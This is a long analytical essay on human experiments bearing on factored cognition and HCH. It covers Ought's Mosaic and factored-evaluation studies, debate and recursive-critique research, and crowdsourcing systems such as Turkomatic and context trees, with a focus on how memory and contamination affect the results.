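Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version of Mosaic, Ought's web app for question trees. As of July 2018, Ought had tried it only informally with single users, and planned to have a human manager assign the work when group tests began (Ought, 2018). This was harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler. The group sessions ran in November and December.

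The tree experiments with returning participants consisted of seven hour-long sessions, held about once a week. Each session had between seven and ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Ought estimated that participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategies and problems with the app.

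Suppose an exam question asks how a story's narrator feels about her home town. The first participant has about 90 seconds, too little time to read the passage, so she asks which words the narrator uses for the town in the opening paragraph and whether the narrator regrets leaving. Other people work on those subquestions and may ask more of their own.

The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace (the page for a single node) at once. It also spread the work evenly over the exam questions and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone went back to the question above them. Each workspace had a time budget, which a participant could use herself or pass on. With ten minutes, for example, she could work for two and give four to each of two subquestions. The whole tree therefore shared the time given to its top question. In HCH every copy gets as much time as Hugh does,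 so a bigger tree has more total thinking time, while a bigger Mosaic tree divided the same total among more nodes and left less for each.

Miller also limited the number of characters going into and out of a workspace. After watching people rush through their 90 seconds, Ought came to prefer these limits to time limits and suggested a cap of 400 characters. A character cap keeps the context small without rushing people, which is closer to Hugh's situation.

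### Twelve times as long

In Mosaic, reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours, roughly 12 times as long. This could be elapsed time or everyone's time added together. In the second session, the group worked on five exam questions. Seven people working for the full hour would have had 84 minutes of combined labour per question, so time was short under either interpretation.

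The group solved only a few of the questions it attempted. Ought thought the group could have solved many or all of them with more time. If so, the failures were mostly due to short sessions. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since nobody had shown that any of the questions was impossible to split.

Ought's remedy was to add oracles, who had full background information and unlimited time and could answer chosen subquestions directly. Oracles can hide possible failures, and they can also reveal too much. Unlike a copy of Hugh, who would know only the subquestion, an oracle may know the exam question at the top of the tree. She can then see why someone is asking about the opening paragraph, and may write an answer that resolves the exam question itself.

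### Why the same people came back

At 90 seconds a visit, seven people can make 280 visits in an hour. Spread evenly over five trees, that is 56 visits per tree, or about eight per person. If discussion took up half the hour, each person would still visit each tree about four times. By the middle of a session, then, a participant could easily have seen several parts of the same passage and worked out what the exam question was.

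The rules didn't require her to set this knowledge aside. In early internal trials, Ought had asked people to hold back in certain ways, such as by not using all their time. It then dropped these requests in favour of a "no holds barred" setting, in which participants could do anything the app allowed to answer the overall question.

Fifty-six people could have done the same work without anyone visiting a tree twice. Each would have visited all five trees once and finished in seven and a half minutes. But they would all have been beginners, and beginners had caused much of the trouble in Relay. Ought was also still changing the app, and returning participants could tell whether a new version was better than the last. Nearly all of Ought's improvements to Mosaic came from participants' suggestions.

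A regular group was therefore a sensible choice for learning how to run experiments, and Ought described the sessions as exploratory rather than as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. The sessions were much less useful as a test of HCH. The participants weren't isolated, so their solving an exam question doesn't show that isolated people could have solved it. People can also answer some SAT questions without reading the passage. The sessions also couldn't measure how much harder true isolation makes the work, which Ought had hoped in July to learn.

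When pressed for a conclusion about feasibility, Ought said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident the group could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Norms that not everyone followed

Participants discussed strategy in a chat during the sessions and built up a shared document of proposed strategies and norms. One open question was what to do with spare time. Suppose a participant has eight minutes for her part of the tree and needs only three. She could use the other five to double-check her answer, or return them for someone else to use. Either rule can work if everyone follows it. But if her colleagues hand out time generously because they expect the surplus back, and she keeps it, another branch may run out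 of time.

Ought came to see shared norms as very important, but by the end of the year the group did not consistently agree on them or follow them. Hugh's copies would avoid this problem because they would all settle on the same norms. So even after two months together, the participants were less coordinated than Hugh's copies would be, and they also knew more about each tree than HCH allows.

The strategies document need not count as a departure from HCH, because Hugh could read it before his first question. An experimenter could test how much the document matters by giving it to newcomers and comparing them with the regulars on new exam questions. If the newcomers did nearly as well, the regulars' advantage would come mostly from advice that anyone can read. A large gap would suggest that the regulars had learned things that aren't in the document.

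### An honest expert and a malicious one

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and began asking them to check answers that others had produced, which it calls factored evaluation. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would decide which of two proposed answers, "dog" or "cat", was better. Ought said it made the change partly because checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and because if experts can already give good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work piece by piece. Another reason was that the trees needed to produce answers had turned out to be extremely large.

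Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, explains the method with a decision about laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of possible complications, and another says it will pay for itself within ten years. A layperson can't tell who is right, but she can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and see which of two lists better matches the factors they mention. This helps her judge which factors matter, which helps her judge the advice.

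In the experiments, the experts had read a text that the judge had not. A typical question was what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. An honest expert and a malicious one each gave an answer, and the judge had to pick the honest one. She could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the whole review. She could ask the experts up to six questions. They could mislead her in other ways, but they could not lie about quotations or where these appeared in the text.

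Each of her questions began a new round, in which the experts gave two answers and a different judge, who could also ask up to six questions, chose between them. The process stopped wherever a judge chose without asking any.

The judge plays Hugh's part in this game. If every judge below her picks the honest answer, she gets reliable answers to her questions, as Hugh would from his copies. But she never writes an answer herself, because the experts do that after reading the entire text. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that people can check an answer piece by piece, not whether they can produce one that way, as HCH requires.

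The game also depended on the judge not knowing the subject. One question, based on a Wikipedia article, was whether Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice, could have worked. A judge who had watched a documentary about it would hardly need the experts, and one who read a lot of music criticism might remember how reviewers received a particular album.

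### Two months without an answer

By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments, an average of about two and a half hours each. Ought had advertised for contractors at $25 an hour who would work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because it expected players to need time to build skill. If the figures were exactly 60 and 150, at most half of the participants could have been working the five-hour minimum.

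Ought's tree with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments ran for more than two months without producing an answer to its top question. Its 22 participants had about nine assignments each, or one a week. A full tree with six questions per judge reaches 42 subquestions after only two levels (6 + 36), although Ought's tree may have been deeper and less regular.

If each of the 43 questions, including the top one, had a single judge, at least 21 of them went to someone who had already judged another question in the tree. Nine assignments at 650 characters each come to 5,850 characters, while the film reviews in Ought's next experiment ran to about 5,000. A regular judge could in principle have read as much text as a whole review, although some of it would have been repetition.

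The judge at the top is choosing between two answers, so she only needs to remember from some other node which one the honest expert was defending. After a week between assignments, she might have forgotten the details of a review but still remember that.

The delay could also make the game harder than HCH. Hugh remembers why he asked each subquestion, but a judge in a tree that lasts for months may forget and have to reconstruct her thinking from her notes.

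To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed on a single path down the tree to explore, and each yielded to the other's answer everywhere else. With six questions per judge and three levels below the top, this reduces the number of judgments from 259 to four. It is also easy to give each of the four to a different person, so that nobody gets two nodes of the same tree. But nobody checks the other branches, so mistakes there survive.

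Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. It published no success rate for the game, so the experiment with the most participants has no score that could be adjusted for the effects of memory or practice. The experiment is mainly useful for what it showed about the participants.

### Strategies and private jokes

Ought had expected clear rules and regular feedback to be enough for good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as people tried to win. Some interesting tactics did emerge, but many were specific to this game or to Pitchfork reviews. For instance, a judge might learn to ask for a review's closing sentences, because critics often put their verdict there. That would help her win games, but it wouldn't teach her anything about evaluating an argument over climate policy.

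Ought also listed some strategies that seemed more promising:

| Strategy | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Claim Validation | Splits each answer into separate claims, then has the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about which evidence is better |
| Malicious Credences | Asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, and which parts of it are likely to mislead |
| What procedure should I use? | Asks the experts how to decide between the two answers, then follows the procedure |
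| Factored Justification | Has the experts set out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, then checks both |

Participants and Ought's researchers both contributed to these ideas, but Ought thought that none was sufficient on its own. Its employees had also found good strategies hard to invent. Ought decided that the work needed a few people concentrating on it, preferably with a background in probability and logic, rather than many people trying "here and there". It planned to devise strategies itself from then on and have participants carry them out, starting with single-layer trees.

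This is evidence against one optimistic view of HCH, that sensible people given a question and some helpers will soon work out how to divide the question. It is weaker evidence against an HCH whose Hugh has spent months studying decomposition before he starts, because someone who plays for two and a half hours a week is a poor substitute for him, however long she stays with the group.

The participants also developed a culture. Ought thanked them and mentioned that they liked to "sneak in Easter Eggs of humor into their malicious answers" and supported one another in tough times. A regular judge could learn to treat a joke as a sign of the malicious expert. Suppose one malicious answer in ten contains a noticeable joke, but only one honest answer in a hundred does. Exactly one of the two answers would then have a joke in about 11% of judgments, and that answer would be the malicious one about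 92% of the time. A judge who used this clue and otherwise guessed at random would be right about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

Ought did not report that anyone chose answers this way, and with these invented numbers the effect is small. Writing style could be a stronger clue. If the same person played the malicious expert throughout a tree, a judge who recognised the expert's phrasing from an earlier round would know which answer to reject, regardless of what the two answers said. A newcomer or an outside auditor could read the same text without recognising the phrasing.

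### Later trees with people in them

In Ought's next study, the film-review experiment, some participants again judged several steps of the same tree. Elsewhere, AI models did most of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI team that included Christiano trained a language model to summarise whole novels. Software cut each book into sections, and the model summarised these, then summarised batches of the summaries until one summary covered the whole book. Trained human labelers wrote or compared summaries at individual nodes, and the model filled in the rest of the tree. People could have done all of it, but the team considered this "prohibitively expensive".

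Someone summarising a late chapter needs to know what happened earlier, so each node came with the summaries of preceding sections at the same level. This put what a returning participant would have carried in her head into the written context, where anyone could inspect it. In the last phase of training, Wu and colleagues picked a level of the tree at random and then a node within it, so labelers did not have to work through a book from start to finish. The nodes were therefore less isolated than in HCH, but much less depended on what labelers remembered.

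The labelers also didn't have to decide how to break up the text, because a fixed rule did that. About 5% of the resulting book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. A model wrote these summaries, so that figure is weak evidence of how a tree made only of people would perform.

A later experiment did use people at every level. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, answer exam questions and then critique one another's work. The questions were multiple choice, with 64 in each of five tasks. A critic read two people's full solutions to a question and gave her own answer. A second-level critic read those solutions and two critiques of them, then gave an answer too. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

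A second-level critique takes five pieces of work in all, so the fairest comparison is with a vote among five people who answer separately:

| Task | One person | First critique | Second-level critique | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
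| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 84% |

The second-level critics beat the vote on every task, though some of the margins were very small. On the visual puzzles, the difference was one question out of 64. The gain in mathematics was much larger. Adding a third level raised accuracy to 94% in mathematics and 67% in English, compared with 86% and 57% for a vote among seven.

These results are encouraging for people building on each other's work, but no one in the experiment split a question into smaller ones or had to work without seeing the whole problem. Every critic saw the original question and everything written at the levels below her, so her context grew with each level.

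The same people also worked at different levels, because Wen and colleagues assigned work at random so that every participant would take part in various stages. A third-level critique draws on seven pieces of work. If nothing kept people from working on the same question twice, random assignment among 32 people would give a 51% chance that at least one person did at least two of the seven. Someone who did two would have had up to 20 extra minutes to think about the question.

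Practice may also have helped, since a critique must be written after the solutions it discusses. Average time on an English question fell from 18.4 minutes for a first answer to 14.2 minutes for a third-level critique. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that critiquing gets easier at higher levels, but annotators would also speed up as they got used to the exam.

The third level was less successful when AI models wrote the solutions and earlier critiques. The same annotators were less accurate at the third level than at the second in three of four comparisons. The questions in these comparisons were harder, so the worse results may have had nothing to do with who wrote the critiques.

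## The film-review experiment and its checks for contamination

In Ought's film-review experiment, its employees wrote short arguments about film reviews, and each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought no longer asked participants to split questions. William Saunders and five colleagues published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Of Ought's experiments with people, this one had the most careful checks on what participants already knew and what they had seen elsewhere in the tree.

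### A claim tree about a banned film

An employee acting as the expert read a randomly chosen review from Roger Ebert's website and wrote a root claim about it. She had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false, and Ought used her verdict as the correct answer. She then wrote subclaims to support the root claim and picked quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A different expert chose rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step.

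One root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

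The tree therefore had five steps. At the top step, judges assumed that all four subclaims were true and rated the likelihood of the root claim from 0% to 100%. At each of the other four steps, judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and rated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted a root claim only if the combined rating passed a threshold at every step.

This root claim was false, but it passed. The reviewer had welcomed the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims showed that he welcomed the spread of its politics. Judges at the top step missed this gap. The rebutter couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and the review couldn't contain an explanation of what was wrong with the argument.

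A copy of Hugh at the top step could have asked exactly what the reviewer was glad about, but Ought's judges could not ask questions. The experiment therefore tested only whether isolated people can check an argument that someone else has already split up.

Ought made 51 trees in three versions each and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments at every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones.

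| Version | What a judge saw | Steps | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The root claim alone | 49 | 826 |
| Depth 1 | The root claim with quotes for and against it | 49 | 344 |
| Depth 2 | The root claim with its subclaims, or one subclaim with its quotes | 207 | 1,552 |

That makes 2,722 judgments in all.

### Guessing from the claim alone

Depth 0 was the baseline, in which judges saw no context for the claims. They could have beaten chance if they knew the films or if the experts' false claims sounded different from the true ones, but they did no better than chance. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

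Guessing by coin toss would get 25 or 26 claims right on average, and 20 or fewer about 8% of the time, so the low score may just be bad luck. But it makes it unlikely that wording and outside knowledge together gave judges a large advantage. If they had let judges get 60% of claims right, a score of 20 or lower would occur only about once in 500 experiments.

The baseline is a better check on wording than on knowledge of the films. One root claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", with no film named. Unless Ought supplied the title, a judge who had seen the film couldn't use what she remembered. At depth 2, she might have recognized the film from a quote that mentioned an actor or a character.

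The subclaims could also have contained clues. Ought warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, in which case a judge could do well by noticing clumsy arguments. The baseline also doesn't measure the effect of memory carried between steps, because a depth-0 judge has no other step to remember.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) built a similar check into the task in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read, while two human debaters argued and quoted short passages from it. Each judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate began, and in 91% of debates these probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Individual estimates can identify a judge who already knows the answer, whereas a group median of 50% could hide several. *Debating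 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which had 30 human judges, also includes a "naive judge" baseline to measure worst-case performance.

### Judges who had seen another step

Many participants in the film-review experiment judged several steps of the same tree. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and Ought had a limited pool of participants, who also needed a steady supply of work. Ought tended to prioritize collecting more judgments over reducing the risk of contamination. If judges had been assigned at random from a pool of 60, about 18% of depth-2 judgments would have come from someone who had already judged another step of the same tree. With 30 active judges, the share would have been about a third.

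A judge who returned to the same tree could learn a fair amount about the review. Quotes and rebuttals were limited to 200 characters each, so someone who judged every step of an average tree could have read nearly 1,500 characters of a review that might be 5,000 characters long. Suppose a judge checks the subclaim about the reviewer's excitement and sees a quote praising the banned film's artistry. If she later gets the top step, she may notice that the root claim is about politics and correctly give it a low rating. But she would have used evidence that an isolated judge at that step didn't have. Judges explained each rating in writing, so an auditor might discover this if the judge mentioned the quote.

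To limit contamination, Ought avoided, when possible, giving people a second step of the same tree. It showed each person either the depth-1 or the depth-2 version, not both. It also asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded their judgments if they said yes.

The last of these precautions was meant to catch any contamination the scheduling missed, but it relied on people noticing and admitting what they knew. A judge may have forgotten where she picked up an impression of the film, or she may remember the earlier step but believe it didn't affect her rating. Ought gave more specific instructions about contamination partway through the experiment, so participants may have reported it less reliably before then. Ought did not report how many judgments it excluded. It also did not compare returning judges with people new to the tree, which would have tested for contamination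 without relying on participants to notice it.

Even a little undetected contamination could matter. If it affected 3% of the depth-2 judgments, that would be about 47, or nearly one per tree. Under some of Ought's rules for combining ratings, a single very low rating could be enough to reject a claim.

The depth-1 results show that people could tell some true claims from false ones without remembering other steps. A depth-1 tree has only one step, and judges still did better than the depth-0 baseline. With the most favourable settings Ought could find for each depth, judges classified 65% of claims correctly at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. Memory may still have affected the depth-2 result. An argument at that depth has four or five steps, which gives judges more chances to go wrong, and memory may have made up for some of their mistakes.

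Michael and colleagues were stricter, and let each participant judge only one question about each story. They also held back each debater's speech until both debaters had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each judge read a whole debate, so one person per question was enough, but an average film-review tree would have needed 32 people under the same rule, each contributing only one judgment.

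### Combining judges who disagree

Ought had expected to combine several ratings per step to smooth out occasional errors. But the ratings varied widely, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

Its method had two settings, a percentile and a threshold. Suppose eight judges rate a step 15, 40, 55, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90%. The 25th percentile of these ratings is 51%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. The 50th percentile is 65%, which fails if the threshold is 75%. The 1st percentile is 17%, close to the lowest rating anyone gave, and fails if the threshold is 29%. Ought reported results for all three of these combinations, and for a fourth that it had chosen to get the best results at depth 2:

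| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% (best fit) | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims that Ought classified correctly. The accuracy in the last row is barely better than the 0.51 that Ought would have got by rejecting every claim.

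Ought chose the best-fit settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. It ran the same search at depth 0, where judges had no evidence, and found settings with a precision of 1.0. With those settings, Ought accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. The recall is better evidence that judges learned something from the arguments, because Ought accepted ten true claims at depth 2 and only two at depth 0.

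The best-fit rule nearly gives every judge a veto, because a rating below 23% from any one judge would usually get the claim rejected. An average tree had about 32 ratings. If each rating in a true claim's tree had an independent 2.7% chance of being that low, the claim would survive 42% of the time, which is the recall Ought found. Tiredness, a misread quote or an unusually strict judge could easily produce that many low ratings, enough to account for all the true claims the rule rejected. The number of judges per step also varied, and a step with more judges was more likely to get a stray low rating.

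Copies of Hugh would probably agree much more closely, so the choice of percentile would matter less. If Hugh is careful, his copies would avoid most of the stray ratings and accept more true claims. But the participants' differences also helped the veto rule, since one sceptical person could stop a false claim that copies with a shared blind spot would all accept.

### Poor judgment or missing evidence

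Ought looked at individual mistakes using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed, although its published precision implies that eight false claims passed. Many trees had more than one problem.

| Mistake | Reason Ought gave | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 |
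| | Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |
| True claim rejected | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | The truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 |
| | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
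| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

A more skilful judge might have noticed the missing evidence in the first row. However, seven of those eight trees also had steps that Ought considered too complex, so it's hard to tell whether the judges or the steps caused the errors. Most of the other reasons concern the experts' work or the material. In eight of the 21 trees, Ought doubted its own answer key, so some of these judges may have been right.

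The root claim in one tree was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes came from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), in which he complains that the film reduces activists to "rich kids angry at their parents" and becomes a movie about "slumming brats". A reader seeing only these phrases could reasonably picture teenagers, but Vishnevetsky was calling adults immature. Two paragraphs later, he describes one member of the group as a "Stanford-trained former aid worker".

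Ought describes the problem with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the short quote and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A perfect judge who saw only the quote should therefore rate the claim above 60%, so the step would pass a 50% threshold. Better or more rested judges would not have prevented this mistake. A better rebuttal might have helped by quoting the phrase about Stanford, which fits easily into 200 characters, but that phrase shows only that one member of the group was an adult. In HCH, Hugh could ask how old the activists are, and a copy of him with a reference to the review could look for every clue to their ages.

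Contamination would have improved the score on a tree like this. If the judge had seen the line about Stanford in another step and remembered it, they could have rejected the claim, and the 200-character limit would have looked less harmful than it was.

Other arguments failed because the evidence was spread over too much text. One reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a long paragraph describing the indifference and hostility its heroine faces. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence in it gives much indication of the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to handle such evidence better.

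The pattern of disagreement among judges also suggests that skill was only part of the problem. Judges consistently gave some true claims very high ratings, so people from this pool could agree when a step was clear. Ought concluded that the task was probably not clear enough and suggested trying something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Ought could have measured the effect of skill by checking whether the judges who did well on half of the trees also did well on the other half, but it reported no such comparison.

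### Trees written by Ought's own staff

The people who wrote the claims knew what the experiment was for. The same employee wrote both the claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The claims also had to stay close to the text because the trees were small. Ought acknowledged that its results might not apply to a broad range of claims, though it took the mediocre scores as a sign that it hadn't picked an especially convenient set.

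This selection should have favored depth 2, and so should the greater amount of text its judges could read. At the top step of a depth-2 tree, a judge saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal quotes, while a depth-1 judge saw at most 400 characters in total. The real difference was smaller because some of the extra text was a standard template with no information. Even with these advantages, depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1. At the best settings for each, depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim.

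If adding a layer of subclaims doesn't improve the results, the experiment provides little support for the idea that decomposition lets people judge things they otherwise couldn't. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because the effect of one extra layer may be too small to detect with 49 trees.

For a future version, Ought wanted to fix the settings in advance, write claims independently of the trees, give every judge the same amount of text and recruit more participants. But it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before these results came out, and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

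## Crowdsourcing systems that let strangers divide the work

Ought's participants returned often enough to learn about the trees they worked on. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms are closer to HCH's fresh copies. A stranger accepts a small task, sees only what it contains, earns a few cents or dollars, and leaves. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) identifies Amazon Mechanical Turk as the platform researchers use most. There, a "requester" posts tasks, workers choose among them, and the requester approves or rejects the results. These workers should bring little hidden state from other nodes, but almost every node has a different person, with different habits.

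### A crowd that plans its own work

In most crowdsourcing systems, the requester decides how to split the job. *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) describes a system that lets the workers decide.

Suppose a requester wants an essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The worker who receives this request does it if she judges it small enough. Otherwise she splits it, perhaps into the case for a ban, the case against and a conclusion. Other workers do these subtasks or split them again. Once the pieces are finished, a worker merges them into an answer to the task they came from. This worker need not be the one who split the task, whereas in HCH Hugh combines the answers to his own subquestions.

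Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Turkomatic also let requesters watch the tree grow, rewrite tasks and answers, and ask for new ones, which improved the results substantially.

A requester who steps in knows what the job is for and can see all of it. Nobody in HCH can see the whole job, not even the Hugh at the top. Supervision is therefore a large departure from HCH that helps the work, so the unsupervised runs are the better guide to HCH.

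The unsupervised runs could go wrong because a stranger misread a subtask or because the subtask left out necessary information. Suppose a subtask in the essay tree reads "List the main arguments". One stranger lists arguments for the ban, and another lists arguments on both sides. A copy of the person who wrote the subtask would be more likely to guess which she meant. But if the subtask never mentions cars, a copy can't do it either. A requester who rewrites the subtask fixes both problems, so the improvement doesn't show which was more common.

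An experimenter could distinguish ambiguous wording from missing information by asking several workers to restate a subtask before doing it. If their restatements differ, they are reading the same words differently. If the restatements agree and the work still doesn't fit the job, the subtask description probably left something out.

### Putting the overview back

In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) studied the loss of context more directly. They asked workers to find the most important scenes in a 4,193-word detective story cut into 29 pieces and a 104-minute film cut into 30.

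In the story, two police officers are suspected of leaving a man to die in a fire. One says the man was already cold when she touched him, but the other says he felt warm. The second officer had just been slapping snow onto another man whose clothes were on fire, so his own hands were cold enough that a dead body felt warm. Someone who read only the passage about the snow would have no reason to think it matters, and neither would a copy of Hugh.

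A context tree restores the missing overview in two passes. On the way up, workers summarise a few neighbouring pieces, and workers at the next level vote for the best summaries and combine them, until one summary covers everything. On the way down, other workers read the summaries that lead from the top to their part of the tree. They describe the most important event in each branch below and rate it from 1 to 7. Software then converts each rating into a score:

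score = (rating ÷ that worker's highest rating) × average score of the parent.

If a worker rates three scenes 3, 3 and 6, and the scenes' subplot has a score of 0.5, the scenes score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. No scene can score higher than its subplot, and whether a worker tends to give high or low numbers makes no difference.

Verroios and Bernstein compared four ways of rating the scenes:

| Method | What each worker saw | Cost for the story | Cost for the film |
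|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Four consecutive pieces | $22 | $60 |
| Summary only | The same, plus the top-level summary | Not given | Not given |
| Context tree | Part of the tree and the summaries above it | $70 | $210 |
| Global | Everything | $40 | $80 |

Four experienced freelancers who had read or watched everything provided the correct ranking. For shortlists of up to eight film scenes, the context tree's choices matched theirs three to four times as often as the local method's did. For shortlists of up to 11 story passages, the tree's precision averaged about 50% higher than the local method's. One of the tree's rankings shared three of its top five passages with the freelancers' ranking, including the one about the snow.

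With six scenes to choose, the tree's choices did not differ significantly from those of workers who had watched the whole film, but for the story, workers who had read everything did better than the tree. These tests are better evidence about the raters than about the method, because Verroios and Bernstein collected ten ratings per node and analysed every possible set of four, but used the same summaries each time. Another crowd might have written worse summaries, and one story and one film are a small sample.

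The summary-only method helps explain why the local workers failed. Its workers were also strangers who used the rating scale in their own ways, and nobody adjusted their ratings. Yet on the story they did about as well as the full context tree, so most of the local workers' errors there must have come from missing context. On the film, they did better than the local workers but worse than the context tree. Verroios and Bernstein think the summary left out too many plot details, but the context tree also adjusted the ratings, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

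### What the overview costs

Let n be the number of pieces, T the time it takes to read or watch one, r the number of workers per node, and b the number of branches at each node. The local method takes Trn of labour. Verroios and Bernstein estimate that a context tree takes

2Trn + 3Tr(n − 1)/(b − 1).

With 30 three-minute pieces, four workers per node and three branches, the tree takes 20.7 hours of work, against six for the local method. For a long text, the ratio between the two approaches 2 + 3/(b − 1), where b is the number of branches, so it is 3 when b is 4. The ratio doesn't grow with the length of the text, which is encouraging for HCH. But the formula covers only hours. A longer text also needs more levels of summaries, and a detail such as the snow could be dropped at any of them.

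The context tree also cost more than paying four people to watch the whole film. It is worth the money only for material too long for one person to get through, and nobody could produce a global ranking of such material to check the tree's results against.

Verroios and Bernstein tried one much larger problem, a grid puzzle of 462,400 words. Related words, such as a run of animals, traced out letters and digits, and sequences of those traced out a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, most of the player's racket and torso were missing. Workers then saw the draft picture and rated how much each element below contributed to it, which made the picture much clearer. Hugh could do the same by including a draft answer in a second round of subquestions. But if the draft is wrong, the people below may find evidence for it anyway.

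### Which failures copies of one person would share

Several of the problems that Verroios and Bernstein had to design around came from using strangers:

| Problem | Would copies of Hugh have it? |
|---|---|
| A detail looks trivial to someone who doesn't know the ending | Yes |
| A summary leaves out something that matters later | Yes, although Hugh could ask about it |
| People overrate whatever they have just spent time on | Yes, if Hugh does |
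| Two summaries call the same character by different names | Rarely |
| One person's 5 means the same as another's 7 | Rarely |
| Someone rates a scene without reading the summaries | Only if Hugh is careless |

The requester dealt with the naming problem by supplying a list of approved names, which gave the workers a consistency that copies of Hugh would already have. Removing differences between strangers in this way makes the remaining failures better evidence about HCH. But the local workers could not ask questions, while a copy of Hugh who read about the snow could ask whether anyone's hands mattered later, if he thought of it. The local method's performance is therefore closer to a lower limit on what HCH could do than to an estimate of it.

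### Whether the strangers were really isolated

Mechanical Turk gives workers no way to talk to each other, so researchers often treated them as independent. Gray, Suri and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, found that they were not. They interviewed 118 workers in India and collected 1,364 surveys from workers in India and the United States, covering four platforms. They also posted a Mechanical Turk task asking workers to mark their location on a map, and received 4,856 responses. About 41% of these workers had found the task through an online forum, and 36% by searching the site.

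Most of this cooperation concerned which tasks paid well and which requesters were reliable, so workers learned nothing from it about the rest of a tree. Some workers also got help with the tasks themselves. Roughly 10% of survey respondents typically asked a friend, a relative or a forum when they didn't understand a task's instructions. One married couple passed tasks back and forth, with the wife taking language tasks and the husband taking visual ones. Another worker's sons helped her sort search terms. In the notation πᵢ(c, s), the experimenter assumes that one account means one i, but two people may be using the account, so a limit of one node per account doesn't guarantee one node per person.

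Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, measured how common such contact was. In August and September 2015, they paid 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to choose a nickname, swap it with any workers they knew, and enter the nicknames they received. The sample was probably most of the platform's active workforce. Only 1,389 workers, or 13.4%, had a link to anyone else. These workers had 5,268 links among them, with a median of two each and a maximum of 321.

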